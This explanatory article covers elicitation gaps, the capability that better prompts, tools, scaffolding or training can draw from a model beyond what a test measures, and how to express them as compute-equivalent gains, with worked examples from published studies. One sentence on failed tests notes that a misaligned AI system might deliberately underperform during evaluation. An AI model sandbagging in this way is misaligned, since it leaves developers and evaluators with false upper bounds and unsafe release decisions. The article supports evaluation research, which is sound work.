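# Estimating the size of elicitation gaps in compute-equivalent terms

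## What an elicitation gap is and why it is measured in training compute

An elicitation gap is the difference between the capability measured in a test of an AI model and the capability someone could get from the same model. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better instructions, tools, supporting software, some further training or more computation while the model works. The gap matters most when developers and government institutes test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before its release, because a test that underestimates the model can lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Since 2023, some researchers have expressed the size of these gaps as a multiple of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

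Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, which has traditionally taken most of the compute, the model learns from massive amounts of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, usually on far less data, to follow instructions or handle particular tasks well. Running the finished model is called inference, which also takes compute, and longer answers take more. Testers measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

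A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on how it is run. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, includes tasks on buffer overflows, which let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these. Project Naptime then ran the same model inside new scaffolding, which is software that lets a model take steps, use tools and keep notes. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the case as a warning against treating a low score as proof that a model is weak.

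Large gaps still turn up in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that the software kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it.

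OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found a large gap too. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness (another word for scaffolding) and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can test models from different companies under the same conditions. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one better indicates what a determined user could get out of the model.

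### Five kinds of enhancement

The effort to put such differences on one scale goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They use the term "post-training enhancement" for a technique that improves a model after its initial development. If an enhancement needs extra training, that training typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. They sort the techniques into five kinds.

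Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools. Toolformer trained a fairly small language model to call on a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other tools, and WebGPT taught a model to answer questions with a web browser. Prompting enhancements change only the text that goes into the model, so they require no training. A user might include a few solved examples, or examples of step-by-step reasoning for the model to follow (chain-of-thought prompting). Longer inputs and answers do, however, require more compute each time the model is used.

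Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. AutoGPT, an early example, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, store it and work through it. A more elaborate program called LATS has the model try actions, such as running the code it has just written, and return to an earlier point when an approach goes badly.

Solution choice means generating many answers and submitting one. The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is to train a second copy of the model as a verifier, have it rate perhaps a hundred candidates, and submit the one it rates highest. Finally, data enhancements improve the material for further training. The training data for Minerva, a model for mathematics and science, kept the mathematical notation that ordinary text cleaning strips out. Other researchers had models write programming puzzles and solutions,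 ran the solutions, and trained the models on the ones that worked.

The categories overlap, and the Naptime result combined at least scaffolding and repeated attempts. Repeated attempts add to real capability only if someone can pick out the one that succeeded. This is easy for a software exploit, since the attacker can see whether it worked, but it may be impossible for a long-range forecast until much too late.

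Some changes of set-up bring no improvement. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares swapping one harness for another with running the same harness a second time. On a task set called hard45, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, so much of what looks like a harness effect may be chance. Particular pairings of model and harness did show real effects. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one harness led another by 14 points over two runs. In the same paper, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Plausibly, the very large gaps come from set-ups that lack something the model needs, such as memory or a working interface, and exchanging one competent set-up for another usually matters less.

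### What a test has already captured

"The gain from elicitation" can refer to three different quantities, which GPT-4 Turbo's exploit scores illustrate. The first is the full gain from the bare model to the enhanced one, which was 95 percentage points, from 5% in the first test to 100% in the best later result. The second is the part of that gain a tester captures. A tester who used the new scaffolding but allowed only one attempt per task would have reported 71%, capturing 66 of the 95 points. The third is the remaining gap, which would have been 29 points for that tester.

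Only those 29 points belong in a correction to the tester's result. Adding the full gain would count the scaffolding twice. The mistake is easy to make, because studies of enhancements report gains over whatever baseline their authors chose, and the baseline may be a bare model or one that already has several enhancements. One technique in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, for instance, trains a verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, and its gain is an improvement over a model that already had an ordinary verifier. (When gains are multiples of compute, the correction works by division rather than subtraction.)

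Readers need to know how testers ran a model to understand what a test captured, but publications often leave this out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Some of these papers covered reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full texts in that group disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. They argue that a capability claim without its set-up is a claim about one test configuration.

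The other end of the gap is harder to define because what "someone could reach" depends on who is trying. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the target on the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A model's remaining gap is therefore larger for a well-funded state than for an amateur.

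### Why a passed test and a failed test carry different weight

When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on its capability, which later discoveries can only raise. Some caution is still needed, because a benchmark task may only loosely resemble the real activity.

Failing a test is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than passing one. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester used a poor prompt or left out a tool. Yet developers rely on failures to decide that a model is safe. To release it without special protection, a developer needs to believe that no plausible user will get it past some dangerous level of capability. That requires an upper bound on what the model can do with any set-up those users might try.

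Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests cannot supply one, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation is as good as it could be. They allow a partial exception for human misuse. In that case, testers need to find only the abilities that attackers could find, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training or the freedom to train it for the dangerous task. Those advantages shrink if someone steals the model. The exception does not cover a misaligned AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities its testers never brought out or underperform in the test on purpose.

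No finite set of failed attempts proves that a model cannot do something. Developers still have to make decisions, and in place of proof they can use an estimate of how much a test is likely to have missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that elicitation has no clear end point, because some further improvement is always possible. It rejects a rule that testers should put in more effort than any likely attacker as probably too conservative, and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. Davidson and colleagues propose that testers use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and have protective measures start at a capability level below the one that would cause concern. The margin between those two levels depends on the size of the remaining gap.

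Some developers already adjust for individual causes of underestimation. OpenAI counted certain refusals as successes in its GPT-6 Astra tests to get a "conservative upper bound on performance", according to its account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong. This adjustment covers cases where the model could have answered but declined. It doesn't account for missing tools or weak scaffolding, so the bound applies only to the set-up tested, and the model might score higher in a better one.

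### Why percentage points will not do

An obvious unit for measuring an elicitation gap is the percentage point. GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points from Naptime's scaffolding on a single attempt, and GPT-6 Astra gained 36 from a harness that preserved its reasoning. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's programming tool, a gain of 9.5 points.

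The first improvement was not necessarily seven times as large as the last. If a benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty, a small improvement in ability can let a model solve most of them, while the same improvement may add only a few points on a benchmark with widely spread difficulty. Scores also have a ceiling, so a model at 98.6% has almost nothing left to gain, however much the next enhancement helps it on other tasks. The scores may also measure different things. A score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people, whereas an exploit either works or does not. Some language benchmarks use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better.

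Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as the common unit because it can roughly stand in for general capability. Research on scaling laws, the fitted relations between training compute and performance, shows that models trained with more compute do better across a wide range of tasks. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to be multiplied to improve the score by the same amount. Most of the enhancements in their survey, which date from 2020 to 2023, had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. AISI cites a range of five to twenty times training compute.

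### What a gain of 5 means

If an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a mathematics benchmark, the enhanced model scores as well as an unenhanced model from the same family trained with five times the compute. The factor of 5 applies to training compute, not to the score. The score may improve by many or few percentage points, depending on how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with compute.

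The enhanced model is also not as good in general as one trained with five times the compute. More pre-training tends to improve performance on many tasks at once, while many enhancements are narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with history questions. Toolformer improved on several kinds of task but not significantly on translation, even though translation software was one of its tools. This matters for safety decisions because a gain of 20 on school mathematics may have no bearing on hacking, and a modest average gain may hide a large one in the field that worries the tester.

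The multiple also depends on the scale of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in training methods, treats the gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier gives the gain at only one level of compute. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, so a figure measured on a small model may be too low for a large one.

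Compute-equivalent ratios have no meaning when a bare model cannot do a task at any size, because no amount of extra training compute would match the enhancement. This happens when a task requires running code or browsing the web, so it affects scaffolding most. Nobody can say how much more training GPT-4 Turbo would have needed to reach 71% on the exploit tasks without Naptime's software, and possibly no amount would have been enough. Davidson and colleagues left several scaffolding techniques without an estimate for this reason, and they reasonably recommend the measure only for a rough sense of an enhancement's significance. A rough multiple can still be useful to a developer who has to allow for enhancements and would otherwise be guessing in percentage points.

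### Effective compute

Developers also improve their models by finding better training methods, and this progress can also be measured in training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer trains a new model with 3 times the compute of the old one, and uses methods that need only a third as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown 3 × 3 = 9 times. With the old methods, the developer would have needed 9 times the original compute to get the same result.

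Authors differ on whether to include elicitation in the product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) first defines effective training compute from physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, then adds post-training enhancements as a further factor. With that factor included, an enhancement with a gain of 5 would turn the 9 into 45, if the gain holds at the new scale and for the abilities in question. Some safety frameworks use growth in effective compute to describe how much a model has changed since its last round of tests. Anyone adding an allowance for elicitation to that growth figure has to check whether it already includes one.

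## How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, Davidson and colleagues start with a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, on a benchmark. They add an enhancement and measure the new score, p*. They then estimate C', the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to score p*. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

Testers can measure p and p* directly, but C' is harder to determine because developers have rarely trained a plain model that scores exactly p*. For very large gains, C' can be purely hypothetical because nobody could train such a model. Epoch AI points out that there is not enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than existing ones.

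The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, meaning that they divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text in the way that gives the best performance. The extra compute in C' must also go into general pre-training, since extra training on the benchmark's subject would itself be an enhancement. A gain holds for one model family, which is a set of models that share a design and training method and differ mainly in size. Performance may improve with compute at a different rate in another family.

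### Comparing a small enhanced model with a large plain one

Davidson and colleagues used published results, without running experiments of their own, and set out a procedure that others can repeat. They start with a paper that tests an enhancement and list the benchmarks on which it reports scores both with and without the enhancement. They exclude benchmarks that a language model grades and those that measure fairness or safety instead of ability. On each remaining benchmark, they look for a smaller enhanced model that beats a larger plain one from the same family. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, because a plain model would need even more compute than the larger one to reach the enhanced model's score, p*.

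Toolformer, for example, trained GPT-J to use a calculator and other tools. GPT-J is an open model with about 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The tool training ran for 2,000 steps of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 262 million tokens. Multiplying this by 6 billion parameters and six operations gives roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the original training compute and too little to change the total noticeably.

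*Toolformer* (2023) reports that the small model with tools scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3, the larger plain model, scored 14.0%. The small model with tools also scored higher on two other mathematics benchmarks and on tests of factual knowledge and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 20.7 times the small model's 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on these benchmarks is above 20. It could be much higher, because GPT-3 was the largest plain model in the comparison and still scored far lower.

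A comparison that the enhanced model loses can still put an upper limit on the gain. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Toolformer scored 26.3% with a search engine and GPT-3 scored 29.0%, which suggests a gain below 20. Toolformer beat OPT-66B, a plain model with 66 billion parameters, which scored 18.6%. OPT-66B was trained for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times as much as GPT-J's training. The gain on this benchmark therefore seems to lie between 7 and 20.

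That bracket is less reliable because the three models come from different developers rather than one family. OPT-66B used seven times as much compute as plain GPT-J but scored only 0.1 percentage points higher on WebQuestions, where GPT-J scored 18.5%. On ASDiv, OPT-66B did worse than GPT-J. Almost any useful enhancement would have beaten such a weak large model, so the lower end of the bracket is not very reliable. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two estimates in their survey that mix model families.

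If an enhanced model scores below a larger plain one, but the shortfall is small compared with the range of scores across model sizes, Davidson and colleagues use the compute ratio as a rough point estimate of the gain. When a benchmark offers several valid pairs, they keep the highest ratio. This is reasonable if the gain is the same at every scale, since each ratio is then a lower bound on the same gain. If the gain varies, the highest ratio applies only at the scale of the pair that produced it.

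### Reading the gain off a straight line

A fitted scaling curve can give a point estimate even when no suitable pair exists. The researcher plots the scores of plain models against their training compute and fits a function f, so that f(C) is the score expected from compute C. The compute needed to reach p* is then f⁻¹(p*), and the gain is f⁻¹(p*)/C. Davidson and colleagues recommend this only when there are scores for at least three model sizes and a simple curve fits them well.

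The simplest curve is log-linear, which means each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by r adds D points and the enhancement adds d points, the gain is r^(d/D).

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) provides the numbers for one worked example. It compares two ways to train a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Outcome supervision trains the verifier on whether the final answer was right. Process supervision trains it on a judgement of each reasoning step, so it isn't rewarded for approving a solution that reached the right answer by luck. The paper tests both methods at a large scale and at a small one, where the models had about 200 times less pre-training compute.

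With outcome supervision, the small system solved about 52% of the problems and the large one, with 200 times the compute, solved 72%. Process supervision raised the small system's score by about 8 points, or two-fifths of that 20-point gap. On a logarithmic scale, two-fifths of a 200-fold increase in compute is 200^(8/20), so the compute-equivalent gain is about 8.

This estimate uses only two model sizes and assumes that compute accounts for all 20 points, although the large and small verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions. If compute alone had added 15 points, the same 8-point improvement would correspond to a gain of about 17. However, the enhanced score of 60% lies between the two measured scores, so the calculation doesn't require extrapolation.

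### A fit that stretches too far

The estimate for LATS, the program that has a model try actions and back up when an approach goes badly, does need such a guess. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) reports results on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct, a simpler agent program that alternates reasoning with searches, and 71% with the best version of LATS, an improvement of 39 points.

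To convert those points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used scores from *FireAct* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning agents. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% on HotpotQA and GPT-4 scored 37.2%, a difference of about 15 points. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but GPT-4's is commonly estimated at about ten times GPT-3.5's. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, 39 points correspond to a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400.

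Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain because they had only two data points for the line. The line is also extrapolated a long way, from a 15-point rise in score to a 39-point rise that ends far above either plain model's score.

Other defensible choices change the result considerably. When the models in *FireAct* reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 scored 28.0% and GPT-4 scored 45.0%. Using those scores makes the slope 17 points and cuts the gain to about 200. ReAct scored 38% when it had as many attempts as LATS, and using that baseline with the steeper slope cuts the gain to about 90. The LATS test covered only 100 questions, and an error of five points in either score changes the gain by a factor of about two. The test also gave the program feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a real user could not provide.

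A paired comparison gives a more believable figure for the same program. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 83.8% and plain GPT-4 scored 80.1%, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 10 if the estimates of the two models' training compute are right.

### Reading the gain off an S-shaped curve

A straight line cannot fit the whole range of a benchmark because it eventually predicts scores above 100%. One log-linear fit in the survey by Davidson and colleagues produced a gain of over a million, and they took such results as a sign that the line did not match the real relation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve, with scores rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near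 the ceiling.

Converting percentages to log-odds turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If log-odds rise by b for each tenfold increase in compute, and better elicitation raises them by d, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(d/b).

For example, if an enhancement raises a model's score from 50% to 75%, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the log-odds from 0 to 1.10. If the log-odds of models without the enhancement rise by 1.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, the enhancement improves the score about as much as a tenfold increase would, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 10.

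On the same curve, a rise from 75% to 90% also has a gain of about 10, because the odds triple again, from 3 to 9. A straight line with a slope of 25 points per tenfold increase would give the rise from 50% to 75% a gain of 10, but the rise from 75% to 90% a gain of only 4. The S-shaped curve is fairer to improvements near the ceiling, but it is also very sensitive to small changes there. A rise from 98% to 99% would count as a gain of more than 4, even though it is only one extra success on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

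Epoch AI used an S-shaped curve to estimate the gain from training models to reason at length. It fitted the curve to the scores and pre-training compute of one developer's models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that compute by the compute of the model without reasoning training. For OpenAI's o1 on a set of difficult science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. Epoch AI could not do this for several other model families because it had too few models for a good fit or no estimates of their compute.

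### Choosing the baseline

The size of a gain depends heavily on what counts as the unenhanced model. *Toolformer* reports three possible baselines on ASDiv. Plain GPT-J scored 7.5%, GPT-J with further training on ordinary text scored 9.6%, and a version that had learned to use tools but had them switched off scored 14.8%. The full system scored 40.4%.

With its tools switched off, the model scored 14.8%, slightly above GPT-3's 14.0%. By the paired method, the extra training alone would therefore have a compute-equivalent gain above 20 on this benchmark. An estimate of what the calculator adds should use 14.8% as its baseline, while an estimate of the combined effect of the training and the calculator should use 7.5%.

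Lightman and colleagues similarly had to choose between training their outcome-supervised verifier on automatic checks of final answers and training it on a large verifier's verdicts, which worked noticeably better. They considered the large verifier's verdicts the more relevant baseline but invited readers to decide for themselves. Davidson and colleagues use the strongest unenhanced baseline available, which leads to a smaller gain.

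The most useful baseline for estimating the remaining gap is the set-up that the testers used. For agent tasks that no bare model can do, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs, though they found little data for this in 2023.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Their gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, the standard design of current language models.

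### A bound or a point estimate

A lower bound from a pair of models requires no assumption about the shape of the scaling curve. It is a cautious way to show that an enhancement is useful, but a safety decision based on it may underestimate the gain. For example, a developer who reads "above 20" and plans for a gain of exactly 20 has planned for the smallest value consistent with the evidence.

Point estimates avoid this problem but depend on the fitted curve, as the LATS figures show. It is probably best to report both the bound and the point estimate, with the range that other reasonable slopes and baselines produce. If a larger plain model beat the enhanced one, its compute ratio is also worth reporting because it sets an upper bound on the gain.

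### Extra compute needed or compute saved

Some researchers instead measure how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides the compute of a baseline model by that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. In one of its examples, the best earlier translation model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and a transformer of at least equal quality took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, so the paper puts the gain at 20 or more.

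The two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this condition using a line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. If an improvement shifts the whole line upwards, the gain is the same everywhere, but if it makes the line steeper, the gain varies with scale and the definitions give different numbers.

The compute-equivalent gain can differ greatly from the factor by which an enhancement reduces the compute needed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a plain model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 20%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. With the enhancement, the model scores 30% at 10²² FLOP, and each tenfold increase adds 20 points. At 10²³ FLOP, the plain model scores 30% and the enhanced one 50%. A plain model would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 50%, which is 100 times the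 10²³ FLOP used, so the gain is 100 under Davidson and colleagues' definition. But an enhanced model needs only 10²² FLOP to match the plain model's 30% at 10²³ FLOP, so the enhancement reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10.

Real gains vary in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. In small-scale experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, some techniques made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. These are changes to pre-training, but the gains from prompts and scaffolding may vary too.

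The extra-compute definition suits most questions about elicitation, because the tester has a particular model and wants to know how much more it could do. The compute-saved definition is better for asking how small a model could be and still reach a dangerous level after enhancement. Any published gain should come with its definition and the scale at which it applies.

### Recording the costs

Two enhancements with the same gain can require very different amounts of compute, so Davidson and colleagues record two other figures beside each gain. The first is the one-time compute for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute. The second is the compute per use of the enhanced model, as a multiple of what the baseline needs.

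| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, on mathematics, facts and dates | above 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Process supervision, on mathematics | about 8 | about 0.001% | 1 |
| LATS, on HumanEval | above 10 | none | about 80 |

The figure of 80 for LATS assumes eight rounds, five candidates per round, and two model calls per candidate. Process supervision uses the same compute per use as its baseline (a figure of 1) only because that baseline already generates and rates many solutions. Rating 100 candidates with a verifier takes about 200 times as much compute as producing a single answer.

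An 80-fold increase in compute per answer would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but may not matter to an attacker who needs one working exploit. The table also leaves out human labour. Process supervision relied on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### What a controlled experiment would look like

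Ideally, researchers would run their own measurements instead of borrowing scores. They would train one family of models compute-optimally at several sizes and choose the benchmarks in advance. They would test every model with and without the enhancement, putting equal effort into tuning both versions, then fit one curve to the scores of the plain models and another to those of the enhanced ones. The horizontal distance between the curves is the gain at each scale, and repeated runs would show how much of it is noise.

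Earlier papers have used parts of this design. Lightman and colleagues trained their small verifiers on identical sets of solutions, so that only the type of supervision differed. Toolformer applied its method to five models, from 124 million parameters up to GPT-J, and tested each with and without tools. Models below about 775 million parameters mostly gained nothing from the tools, whereas the larger ones gained a lot, so testing only a small model would have missed the effect.

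The experiment should also test enhancements in combination, because multiplying their separate gains can overestimate the combined gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a gain of 7.9 from using a set of training improvements together, but the product of their individual gains was 21.7.

Cost is the main obstacle. Most outside researchers can't afford to train a family of models near the frontier, and developers often keep the training compute of their existing models secret. Developers are in the best position to run such an experiment, since they often train smaller versions of a model before the full one.

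## Published gains from tools, prompting, scaffolding, answer selection and fine-tuning

For most enhancements, nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and the main source of numbers is still the survey that Davidson and colleagues released in December 2023. It reanalyses papers from 2020 to 2023 on older models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters. Its figures show what each technique added to a model that lacked it. Developers have since built many of these techniques into ordinary training, so a tester who runs a 2026 model usually gets step-by-step reasoning, instruction-following and tool use before adding anything.

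The table below uses the same units for gains and costs as the shorter one above.

| Technique | Test | Gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | facts, mathematics, dates | above 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | long answers to questions | about 13 | about 0.01% | 1 |
| WebGPT with best-of-n | TruthfulQA | above 230 | about 0.02% | grows with n |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | predicting text | 1 to above 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
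| Few-shot prompts | PhysicalQA, CoQA | about 2 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Few-shot prompts | SuperGLUE | above 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K, MAWPS | about 9 | none | up to 10 |
| LATS | HumanEval | above 10 | none | about 80 |
| Verifier | GSM8K | above 26 | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision | mathematics | about 8 | about 0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode's six additions | programming contests | about 6.5 | about 0.45% | under 2 |
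| AlphaCode, 1,000 times more samples | programming contests | above 100 | none | 1,000 |
| Minerva's cleaned data | science; harder mathematics | about 5; above 67 | about 10% | 1 |
| Orca (learning from a teacher) | broad mix | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-generated puzzles | programming puzzles | about 22 or more | about 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | human preference | above 3,900 | 0.3% to 1.8% | 1 |

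A few of these entries differ from the survey's because some of its ratios do not follow from the underlying numbers. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of two models' parameters is also the ratio of their training compute. For the verifier, a footnote gives 175 billion parameters divided by 6 billion as 26. The correct result is 29, although 26 is right if the small model had 6.7 billion parameters, like the small GPT-3 model in the few-shot comparison. The table keeps the lower number. For WebGPT, 175 billion divided by 760 million is 230, where the survey has 220. The two AlphaCode ratios are 6.5 and 108, while the survey gives 5 or 6 for the first and 100 or 102 for the second. These errors are small, but the InstructGPT figure has a larger problem, discussed below.

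### Tools

WebGPT was GPT-3 with a web browser. Its developers recorded people using the browser to answer long questions and trained the model on about 6,200 of these demonstrations. A browser helps because the model can look up facts it never learned or learned badly, and cite the pages it used.

However, the gain of 13 comes from comparing models that all had the browser already. Among these models, using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The figure therefore measures the value of extra demonstrations rather than the value of the browser.

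The larger WebGPT figure adds best-of-n sampling. The developers trained a second model on about 21,500 human comparisons and used it to pick the best of n answers to each question. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Adding the browser and best-of-n sampling improved a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it to 175 billion parameters did, which puts the gain above 230. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high multiple can also arise when extra training does little to raise benchmark scores, which may partly explain this figure.

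Retrieval is a simpler tool. RETRO keeps a database of short passages. As the model predicts a text, the system compares what it has so far with the database, finds the most similar passages and feeds them in. The model then needs to hold less in its own parameters. RETRO's developers added this to finished models by training them on 3% of their original data, and measured how well they predicted text from four collections:

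- On C4, a large sample of web pages, a model with 172 million parameters beat a plain one with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat a plain one with 7.5 billion. Those pairs give gains of about 8 and 17.
- On Wikitext103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, even the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest plain one, for a gain above 43.
- On Curation Corpus and LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference.

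The differences make some sense. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage from clues in the passage itself, so outside text adds little. A database of web text probably contains passages close to a Wikipedia article. But nobody could have predicted the factor of 43 from the LAMBADA results, or vice versa.

### Prompting

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, which a plain instruction may leave unclear. On PhysicalQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and CoQA, which tests questions within a conversation, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and several examples beat a 13-billion-parameter version with one example or none, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the same small model with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version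 without them, a gain of more than 26. Smaller models benefited little from the examples. The longer input makes each use take 5 to 50 times as much compute.

Chain-of-thought prompting helps a language model by getting it to reason in steps. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation per question, as well as a place to keep partial results. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a longer chain of thought gives a model some of the power of a much deeper network.

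The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MAWPS, two sets of math word problems, chain of thought improved the 62-billion model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a compute-equivalent multiple of about 9. On a task of joining letters from several words, it improved the 8-billion model more than scaling up to 540 billion did, so the multiple is above 67. The effect was smaller on other mathematical and common-sense benchmarks, and a second estimate in the same survey, for a different family of models, was far lower.

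### Why agent scaffolds mostly have no number

LATS, with its gain above 10 on short programming tasks, is the only agent program in the table. Davidson and colleagues describe several others but give no multiple for them.

Davidson and colleagues could not convert the gains from some scaffolds, including Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, into compute because they did not find scores for models of different sizes without the scaffolds. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose several next steps, rate them, and search through the resulting tree. On one test, the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, it clearly beat chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting. The program visited about 70 points in the tree for each puzzle and called the model four times at each, so an answer took over 100 times as much compute as a single chain of thought. Parsel breaks a programming problem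 into small functions, has a model write several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5% of a set of programming problems on which earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%.

Other agents do tasks that a bare model cannot do at any size, so more data would not have helped. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing small programs for each skill and storing them for later use. Another agent reads documentation, plans a chemical synthesis and sends commands to a laboratory robot.

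Theory suggests that the two cases differ in kind. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* proposes that some scaffolds help because a model would have to be larger to do the whole procedure in one call than to do each step in a separate call. If so, a finite, measurable compute multiple exists for such tasks. The paper also reports that on modular arithmetic, a model trained to reason at greater length could match, and eventually beat, a model with shorter reasoning and a verifier-guided search. Neither a larger model nor longer reasoning can replace a scaffold that provides access to a robot or a browser.

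### Choosing among many answers

The verifier in the table chose among 100 solutions to each new GSM8K problem. Its developers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, graded the solutions, and trained the verifier to predict which were correct. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, and a model that is right only some of the time will probably be right at least once in 100 attempts. The small model with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter model, even though the developers had trained the larger model on the same problems.

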